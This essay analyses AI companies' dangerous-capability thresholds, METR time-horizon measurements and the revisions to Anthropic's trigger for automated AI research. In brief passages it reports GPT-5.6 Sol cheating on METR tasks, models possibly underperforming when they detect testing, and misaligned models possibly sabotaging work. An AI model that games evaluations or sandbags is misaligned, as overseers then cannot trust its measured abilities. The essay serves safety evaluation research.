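Once a machine achieves something, people have often stopped seeing it as a sign of intelligence, a habit known as the AI effect. Hofstadter, for example, remarked that he used to think chess required thought. He was right that it doesn't, but the habit makes it hard for any result to count as evidence. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a similar argument about biology. Some people were alarmed when AI systems scored in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad test-takers, and others replied that such tests only measure whether a model can repeat what anyone could look up. The virology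 test was harder to dismiss on those grounds, and skeptics then objected that it didn't measure hands-on skill.

Each objection can be reasonable even when dismissing the whole series of alarms is dangerous. Suppose a company dismisses five alarms in a row and has an 80% chance of being right each time. If the cases are independent, the chance that it is right about all five is only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. A company that examines each alarm separately could easily overlook the total risk it has accepted.

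*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a 2025 post, proposes a strict remedy in which companies behave as if they had made conditional commitments several years ago. It imagines that developers had committed in 2020 to pause if an AI seemed deceptive or misaligned, escaped containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. Models have since done all of these things or come close, so the post calls for a pause until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed and companies have put them in place. It argues that whether a model really met each condition doesn't matter, because a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop.

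But early thresholds were guesses, as Anthropic's explanation of its replication trigger illustrates. An imagined threshold is even weaker, because whoever chooses it knows what has happened since. Someone in 2020 might just as well have listed the Winograd challenge, which a system had already passed without having common sense. "Some degree of agentic capabilities" would also cover many harmless products. Still, the proposal is right that people can get used to warning signs one at a time. A company can guard against this without pausing for every old guess by recording each trigger it drops and why.

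Those reasons deserve more suspicion if nobody raised them until a model had met the trigger, though they may still be correct. With written biology tests, people identified the flaw beforehand. In 2024, Karnofsky ranked plain questions as the least realistic kind of test, and that December *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* called for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. The replication trigger is a mixed case. Anthropic explained the change in the same document that made it, but the changelog contains no sign that a model had already met the trigger, so the company doesn't seem to have been escaping an immediate duty.

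Testers can also check whether the ability transfers to new tasks. AI helped novices on nearly all of the eight sets of computer tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, so the knowledge behind the virology scores seems real. In the Winograd result, by contrast, some of the score came from leftover word cues. But the novices' advantage carried over poorly to laboratory work, which is a good reason to discount the 2025 scores as evidence about novices.

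This discount applies only to the models in the trial, which date from mid-2025. Anthropic has since concluded that a later model, Mythos 5, meets its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The trial is therefore not evidence that the models of late 2026 are safe.

A company that rejects a trigger should immediately state what would replace it. Otherwise it can reject the next result too, a problem that recurs with Anthropic's saturated tests for automated AI research. Anthropic did fairly well by this standard in 2024, although its new checkpoint required less than the old trigger. The biology thresholds do worse. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum observed that they all depended on words like "significant" and left developers to judge how much help that meant.

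The laboratory trial makes it easier to choose a number for a trigger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. METR's post gives a 15-percentage-point increase as an example of a result whose policy implications would now be easier to judge. A company could commit to a figure like these before the next trial.

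### Acting before the answer is known

Anthropic took a different approach when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, applying its stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. Under its affirmative-case rule at the time, uncertainty was enough reason to apply them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun work on the safeguards in anticipation of future models, although the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them.

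The safeguards included filters that check requests and answers for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, which makes it harder to steal a file as large as a model unnoticed. The filters target extended help with making a weapon, not single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. They sometimes block legitimate questions and need a moderate amount of extra computing power.

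Ho and Berg concluded that the decision was largely justified, even though they didn't think the available tests were strong evidence that AI could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon. The later trial supports their reasoning, because if Anthropic had waited for it, the model would have gone without these protections for about nine months, and the result would still not have settled the question. METR's post argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, since filters of this kind probably took months to develop.

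These safeguards also required relatively few resources and were fairly easy to reverse, and Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if the model proved to be below the threshold. The same evidence makes a much weaker case for a long pause in development, so the example supports early action mainly where the response is modest.

Anthropic was also still changing its rules. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. On 14 May it stopped requiring the stronger security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, not from a few employees stealing the model. That argument is reasonable for this threat, but a company invites suspicion when it narrows a standard in the same month it applies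 it. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was also unsure how the company distinguished a model that had reached the level from one it only treated as if it had.

When a threshold describes the whole process of making and using a weapon, a model is more likely to be judged below it. Showing that the model has crossed it requires evidence about every stage, while doubt about a single stage is enough to argue that it hasn't. Companies can't ethically run the complete test, so some doubt will always remain. Anthropic again went beyond what its thresholds required with Mythos 5, adding protections against help with new kinds of weapon even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold for them. Intermediate warning levels would make such decisions less improvised.

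A warning level could instead depend on one part of the process, such as how far novices get with AI, how long they take or how often an expert has to correct the model. Several frameworks already have medium, high and critical levels, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests testing separately for bottlenecks such as acquiring materials and troubleshooting. The results of the laboratory trial would not have set off a trigger based on completing the central tasks, but they might well have set off one based on progress through the steps, because the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

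Such levels would cause more false alarms, since a model that helps with one step may not help with the next. The response to each should therefore be light, such as a larger trial or tighter filters. The company would also have to set the required amount of progress before it saw the results, or the argument about what counts as "significant" would restart at every level.

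## Can a dangerous general system leave the triggers unmet?

Missed dangers are harder to study than false alarms because a trigger that doesn't fire prompts no investigation. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale the safety frameworks describe. Researchers can still examine the conditions that would let a dangerous model through, such as uneven abilities, weak testing and heavy use inside a company before release.

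### One missing skill

Some triggers describe a model that can do all of a human expert's work. For example, a model can meet Anthropic's automated-research threshold by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers. A model that did nine-tenths of their work would not qualify this way, even if it made research much faster.

Current models are uneven in just this way. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs and finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. METR found a gap between checkable work and judgement when it updated its tests in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design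 new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The gap is closing, though. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, while models from a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

In practice, people supply the missing judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

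Suppose, to invent some numbers, that AI takes over 80% of a team's work and does it ten times as fast, while people do the other 20% at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes

20 + 80/10 = 28 days.

The team works about 3.6 times as fast, but a trigger that requires AI to replace the whole team has not been met. The missing skill limits the danger, because the project will always take at least 20 days, however fast the AI does its share, so the team can never work more than five times as fast. That limit is reassuring if the danger starts at a tenfold speed-up, but not if it starts at a doubling, which the team has already passed.

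Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Anthropic's threshold also covers a doubling, but a trigger worded only in terms of replacement would not be met.

Tests for weapons abilities can have the same weakness. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes "bottleneck assessments", in which testers look for a skill that an attacker needs but lacks, such as laboratory technique. If the model can't supply that skill, the developer concludes that the risk is low enough. This reasoning is sound for a lone novice, but an attacker who already has laboratory training needs something else from the model. Poor image perception is a similar case. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that models could handle software tasks 40 to 100 times as long as those they could do by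 looking at a computer screen, partly because they perceive images badly. A person working with the model can look at the screen and describe it.

Uneven ability can also mean that the danger really is absent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. A trigger that stays unmet because the model lacks a skill is therefore only a problem if the model's likely users have that skill. An AI company has plenty of researchers with good judgement, so it should be especially wary of concluding that the danger is absent when it assesses automated research.

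### Abilities that combine

Companies set separate thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and autonomous work, and mostly test for each one separately. The Frontier Model Forum describes these assessments as checking whether a model has any of the abilities the developer listed in advance. A model could fall a little short of every threshold and still be dangerous because it has some ability in each area.

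Imagine an attack with three stages. The first requires hacking, the second requires biology, and the third requires keeping a long project going without supervision. A company sets a threshold for each ability at a 50% chance of completing that stage. A general model with a 40% chance at every stage sets off none of the three triggers, and its chance of completing the whole attack in one attempt is

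0.4³ = 6.4%.

Now take a specialised hacking system with a 90% chance at the first stage and 2% at each of the others. It sets off the cyber trigger, yet its chance of completing this attack is only about 0.04%. For this particular harm, the company has a false alarm about the specialist and a missed danger from the general model. (The specialist may still be dangerous as a hacking tool.)

Existing frameworks partly allow for combinations. Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings combines a model's access to sensitive assets with its ability to deceive people and act alone. The Forum also describes "threat simulation assessments", in which participants work through a large part of a realistic attack, with and without the model. Testers then don't have to guess which skill matters most. But these simulations are expensive and may still leave out a stage, as the laboratory trial with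 novices left out obtaining the materials.

### One copy in the test, many in use

A developer may test one copy of a model with a few tools and a modest budget, while users run many copies for days. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting models use more computing power before they answer.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a setting that divides a task among several AI agents, called subagents. On one benchmark it scored 88.8 as a single model and 91.9 with subagents, according to R&D World. The company's previous model, GPT-5.5, scored 88.0. The new model alone improved on that by 0.8 points, and subagents added another 3.1. A safety team that tested only the single model would have missed most of the improvement that users got.

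Many copies also allow many attempts. If the general model in the invented attack made 20 attempts, each with an independent 6.4% chance, it would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.064)²⁰ ≈ 73%.

But real attempts are not independent. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always failed on about a third of the tasks near the limit of its ability and always succeeded on another third. The result varied between attempts only on the remaining third. Repeated attempts would have helped on those tasks, but probably not much on the ones it always failed. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a working exploit and much harder for a choice of research direction.

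Udinmwen reports that researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on computing for coding agents. A cheap test can't show that a model is harmless when someone spends that much on running it.

### Weak elicitation

Even with the right tools, testers may not bring out a model's full abilities. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation. It thought this was unlikely to have hidden much ability, and said it had begun tracking such gaps systematically. Elicitation is also hard to do well on a schedule. Anthropic's review reported that one round of tests finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation. The company then extended the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That should make each test better, but it also gives a model more time to improve before it is tested again.

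The size of the effect varies widely. One paragraph of instructions doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in the Turing test, while a much larger computing budget raised o3's score on the ARC puzzles by only about 12 points. Neither test measured a dangerous ability, so a safety team can't use these numbers to correct its own scores. But because scores can change this much, a low score from a quick test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, particularly when the developer has a reason to want a low score. Models may also perform below their ability because they detect that they are being tested, or for some other reason.

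Outside testers also have limited time. METR says one of its standard measurements typically takes at least one to two weeks. It first tries different tools and settings on a small set of tasks, then makes six attempts at each task in a larger set and has people check suspicious results. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model and used five tasks in an evaluation it called preliminary.

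### METR's time horizon reaches its ceiling

The standard measurement is METR's *time horizon*, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

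P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h*, which METR calls the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the AI works, since an agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. A horizon of eight hours also doesn't mean that a model can do an employee's daily job, because the human experts start each task without background knowledge of the project, and a computer can mark the answers, which is seldom true of office work.

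In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The news site Tokenfeed reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were long enough to test this range. When METR added the model to its public chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

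The estimates had been getting less precise for some time. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the intervals "blow up" when a test is nearly saturated, because a model that passes almost everything leaves few failures to estimate its limit from.

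Suppose a company had promised stronger safeguards once a model reached a horizon of 40 hours. Mythos Preview's interval includes 40 hours, so the result doesn't establish whether the model has reached the threshold. The trigger doesn't fire if the company has to act only on proof that the model has reached 40 hours, but it does fire if the company has to act unless it can show that the model is below 40. The first rule can lead to a missed danger, and the second to a false alarm. Companies that write triggers should therefore decide in advance what happens when a test reaches its ceiling.

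Cheating also made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon hard to estimate in June. METR (2026) detected more of it than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, the estimated horizon was 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The higher figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its test. The lower one may be too low, because a model that took a forbidden shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it.

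The human times are uncertain too. A March analysis by METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noise in them could lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though the true correction might be anywhere from nothing to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis. METR's chart is therefore much better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether a particular model has crossed a fixed threshold, which is what a trigger depends on.

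Equal multiples of the horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR added much longer tasks in November, which lets it measure more capable models. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). But METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure". This is partly because new tasks take so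 much work to prepare. Having three people time each of 40 new 40-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours of expert work, and by the time the tasks were ready, they might already be too easy for the latest models.

Long time horizons can also exaggerate the danger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a week-long horizon as evidence that a model can replace an employee for a week. But it doesn't show how much faster research goes when employees use the model for the parts it does well.

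### In use before release

A test just before release is early enough to catch the danger of public misuse, because until then only the developer has the model. But even before release, thieves might steal the weights, a misaligned model might sabotage the company's work, or the model might speed up the development of its successors. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI's agents were running an internal test.

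METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 illustrates the problem of timing. METR considered whether the new model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. If it had, METR would have found out after the acceleration had begun. METR also did not set out to check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policy.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both cover some internal models, which is much better than testing only at release. But Anthropic has 30 days to publish its analysis, so its staff can use a riskier model for weeks before the company announces it, and outsiders mostly depend on the company to tell them that such a model exists.

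### Would repeated tests and safety margins be enough?

Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that most of these failures only delay the trigger. Abilities tend to rise together, so a model that falls below a threshold will have a successor that exceeds it within months. Regular tests would find the successor, and a safety margin would start the safeguards early enough to make up for the delay.

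Good evidence supports part of this reply. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scores 166 on Epoch's general index, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall and 167 for software. Each model has its strengths, but neither excels at one subject while doing very badly at the other. Repeated testing also worked in August, when OpenAI found signs of Critical cyber ability in Astra before releasing it and tightened security without waiting for proof.

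The size of the margin matters, though. Suppose that a danger begins at a horizon of 40 hours, that horizons double every four months, as METR's original chart showed, and that weak elicitation makes every model look half as able as it is. The underestimate delays the alarm by one doubling, or four months. If the company tests every six months, up to six more months can pass before anyone notices. Over those ten months the horizon grows by a factor of

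2^(10/4) ≈ 5.7.

To avoid missing the danger, the company would have to start its safeguards at a measured horizon of about 7 hours instead of 40. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was already above that in early 2026. A margin this large might be acceptable for filters and better security, but few companies would agree to pause development so far in advance.

A margin also depends on fairly predictable progress. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer that would let a model be scaled up sixfold before it became dangerous. In 2024 the company conceded that it couldn't make such predictions confidently with its methods. It had relied on observation and rough estimates, which it considered safe enough while abilities improved smoothly with scale. Cotra's experience suggests that smooth progress is hard to count on. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon would reach about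 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, when METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. Anthropic had released that model only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours.

Frequent tests and wide margins are therefore a reasonable defence against late testing and moderate underestimates, but they help much less when the test leaves something out. A company that always tests one copy of a model will keep missing what a hundred copies can do, and separate tests for biology and hacking will keep missing an attack that needs a little of both. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recognises that new kinds of ability, such as using a computer, may call for a separate assessment even when a model's ordinary scores are lower than those of its predecessors. In such cases the company has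 to change the test, not just run it more often.

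## Why has Anthropic's trigger for automated AI research been rewritten?

Anthropic has changed the threshold for automated AI research as well as the tests, wording the threshold in five different ways between October 2024 and July 2026. The company worries about this ability because AI that makes AI research much faster could bring all the other dangerous abilities sooner, such as help with new weapons or skilled deception, before anyone is ready to test for them. The danger is therefore the pace of progress, which nobody can measure by testing one model.

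### From a junior researcher to a growth rate

Under version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, a model would meet the threshold if it could either do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method, so a model trained with a method that is twice as efficient counts as if it had used twice the computing power.

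Replacing a junior researcher is a much smaller change than dramatically accelerating the whole field, and it calls for different safeguards. Version 2.1 separated the two in March 2025. For a model that could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic required security against non-state attackers and an affirmative case that explained the risks from misaligned models and how the company had dealt with them. For a model that could dramatically accelerate the field, it required, at a minimum, security that could stop a state from stealing the model.

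Anthropic also put a number on dramatic acceleration. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 computing power for the leading models grew 4.2 times a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8 times, and improvements made after the main training run another 3 times:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year.

The threshold was two years of such progress in one year, a factor of 35², or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. This number is imprecise because the yearly factor of 3 for improvements after training was an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error. If that factor were 2, the threshold would be about 550.

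Anthropic had a simple test for ruling out both levels. It would consider a model below them if the model fell short of the 2024 checkpoint of two- to eight-hour software tasks. The test would no longer work once models passed that checkpoint.

### When the tests stopped ruling it out

By early 2026 it was no longer clear that Anthropic's models fell short of the threshold for automated AI research. METR's central estimate of the time horizon was nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 could not yet replace a junior researcher, but conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly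 more capable than Opus 4.5.

All of Anthropic's own tests of AI research were close to saturation when it released Opus 4.5. Public tests had the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is also only a first step towards original research, and a public test can't measure how much faster a company's own work has become.

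Anthropic therefore came to rely more on asking its staff. Around the release of Opus 4.5, the staff who used AI most estimated their own productivity gain at a median of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times. A mean so far above the median suggests that a few people gave very high answers.

Such answers depend heavily on the question. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) found a median gain of 3 times when it asked about speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times when it asked about the value of the work. People may be quickly finishing many small tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic later reported a fourfold gain for Claude Mythos Preview. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour that passes, for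 meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood considers this very unlikely.

Output is also hard to measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, put this figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. But the calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

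METR was also unconvinced by Anthropic's use of its survey. The company's February 2026 Risk Report had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) objected that the survey was small, its answer options were coarse, its framing could affect the replies, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

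METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. The published evidence was thin partly because much of the evidence was confidential. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that, besides the survey, the report relied substantially on unpublished tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

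### Three versions in under five months

Two weeks after Anthropic's admission, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the reference to a junior researcher and instead covered AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The new trigger applied to fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, though for now Anthropic would test only AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold met once a model could fit two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

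The timing looks bad, because Anthropic removed the junior researcher threshold just as it was finding it hard to show that its models were below that level. The practical loss was smaller than it seems, since Anthropic had already adopted the required security standard in May 2025 because of its biology threshold, and its sabotage reports covered much of what the affirmative case would have. But the policy did lose an early stage. Anthropic wrote that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards, but the removed threshold had been one, and even version 3.4 contains no replacement.

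Readers soon noticed that the new sentence could refer to doubling either the pace at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled on the pace of improvement. The company described this as a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy. That fairly describes what it had meant, since the 2025 wording was already about effective scaling. But the choice mattered a great deal in practice because, if the answers from heavy users of Opus 4.5 were accurate, the model would already have been around the threshold under the productivity reading.

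Version 3.1 also introduced the two routes to the threshold that Anthropic still uses. The replacement route applies if Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The acceleration route applies if the company observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

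This left a problem with the baseline. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI help keeps it steady. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, even though it hasn't sped up. Anthropic decided in July that this should not count, so version 3.4 requires progress to be double both the rate the company would expect without AI and the fastest rate it has actually seen over at least three generations of models without significant AI help. Further acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues, whereas in April it was enough that the trend "could" lead there.

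Anthropic says it made the change because the threshold should capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, and so on. A steady pace of progress doesn't suggest that this has begun. The company adds that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Version 3.4 adds conditions to the acceleration route and removes none, so any case that meets the new version would also have met version 3.1. The July change could therefore only make the trigger fire later or less often.

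### What a doubled rate requires

The policy explains a doubled rate with an example. If computing power grows 3 times a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, effective scaling is

3 × 3 = 9 times a year.

Doubling the rate doesn't mean 18 times a year. It means fitting two years of growth into one, and two years at the old rate give

9 × 9 = 81 times.

AI that helps only with research won't make computing power grow faster. If computing power keeps growing 3-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold a year, instead of 3-fold, to reach 81-fold growth overall (81/3 = 27). Since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, researchers would have to make three years of their usual progress in one.

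Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the reasoning further. Researchers need computing power to try out their ideas, so tripling their working speed wouldn't triple their discoveries. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

research progress ∝ √(labour × computing power).

With the same computing power, tripling research progress takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. That brings Cotra's estimate for late 2026 to about 10 times, although it is very uncertain.

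This explains why Anthropic warned against confusing a doubled rate with doubled productivity. In Cotra's model, staff who work twice as fast are still far below the threshold. This also means that AI will already have changed research enormously by the time the trigger is met.

### Four invented cases

In the table, 1× means the pace matches the baseline and 2× means it has doubled. All four cases are invented.

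| Case | Pace compared with the past | Pace compared with no AI help | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specialised tool doubles progress | 2× | 2× | Met if progress could speed up further | Met if progress seems likely to speed up further |
| AI does 80% of research work, ten times as fast | About 1.45× | About 1.45× | Not met | Not met |
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 1× | 2× | Arguably met | Not met |
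| Extra hardware doubles progress | 2× | 1× | Not met | Not met |

The specialised tool might only find more efficient ways to train models. It could then never meet the replacement route, but it could meet the acceleration route, which doesn't require a general system. If the tool keeps finding improvements that make the next tool better, the trigger is met, as it should be, because the feared harm comes from the pace of progress. If it makes a single leap and then finds no further improvements, progress returns to its old rate and the trigger stays unmet. That also seems right, although the company would have to distinguish a single leap from sustained acceleration while the leap was still happening.

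The 80% case continues the earlier example of a team that works 3.6 times as fast because people still do a fifth of the work. In Cotra's model, research progress speeds up by √3.6 ≈ 1.9 times. Computing power, which supplies half of the growth in the policy's example, keeps its old pace, so the overall rate is

(1 + 1.9) / 2 ≈ 1.45 times the old one.

Even if such a team reached its limit of five times its old speed, overall progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast. People would have to do less than a ninth of the work for progress to double. A company could therefore hand over most of its research to AI without meeting the trigger by either route. An explosion in progress may still be some time away, but a misaligned model would already have many chances to interfere. Anthropic's separate threshold for high-stakes settings has to cover the risk of interference.

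Anthropic's exclusion of the slowdown case is reasonable, but it depends on the slowdown continuing. Suppose that without AI, effective scaling would fall from 9 times a year to 3, and that AI restores it to 9 by fitting two years of progress into one (3 × 3). If the slowdown came from a temporary chip shortage, the same AI could raise the rate to 81 (9 × 9) when the shortage ended, without having improved. The company would get no warning of this from the trigger unless it foresaw the end of the shortage, in which case the word "expect" would oblige it to act.

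The same 81-fold annual increase could come mostly from extra hardware, if computing power grew 27-fold and efficiency 3-fold. Dangerous abilities would arrive just as quickly, and safety teams would have just as little time. Anthropic leaves this case out of the trigger because buying more chips doesn't by itself lead to ever faster progress. Its other thresholds would still apply as the abilities appeared. In practice, the cause of the increase may be hard to identify, since better AI can also earn the money that pays for more hardware.

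### What Anthropic reported in August and September

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, judged the company noticeably less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests were saturated. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products and systems. AI was speeding up research significantly, but Anthropic did not yet believe that it had doubled the speed.

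Anthropic expressed less certainty in the confidential version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its central estimate there just below two and considered this more likely to be too high than too low, then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to this version, used one of the main indicators to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was literally true of that number, but as METR suggested, "roughly two" would have been more informative.

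Critics disagreed with the report's reasoning as well as its presentation. Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report several times conceded a version of his objections but left its conclusions unchanged. METR's later review, which accepted the low rating, was milder.

The estimates then rose within weeks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, and about 1.7 times from the card for a Haiku model. It also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on how much of its research AI does. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extending a short trend that far is risky, but recent forecasts had been too low. The safety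 researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR accepted no payment from Anthropic but did get free use of its models for the work. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

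METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Its main calculation used Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index and gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways to analyse the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap might exist because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate their later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

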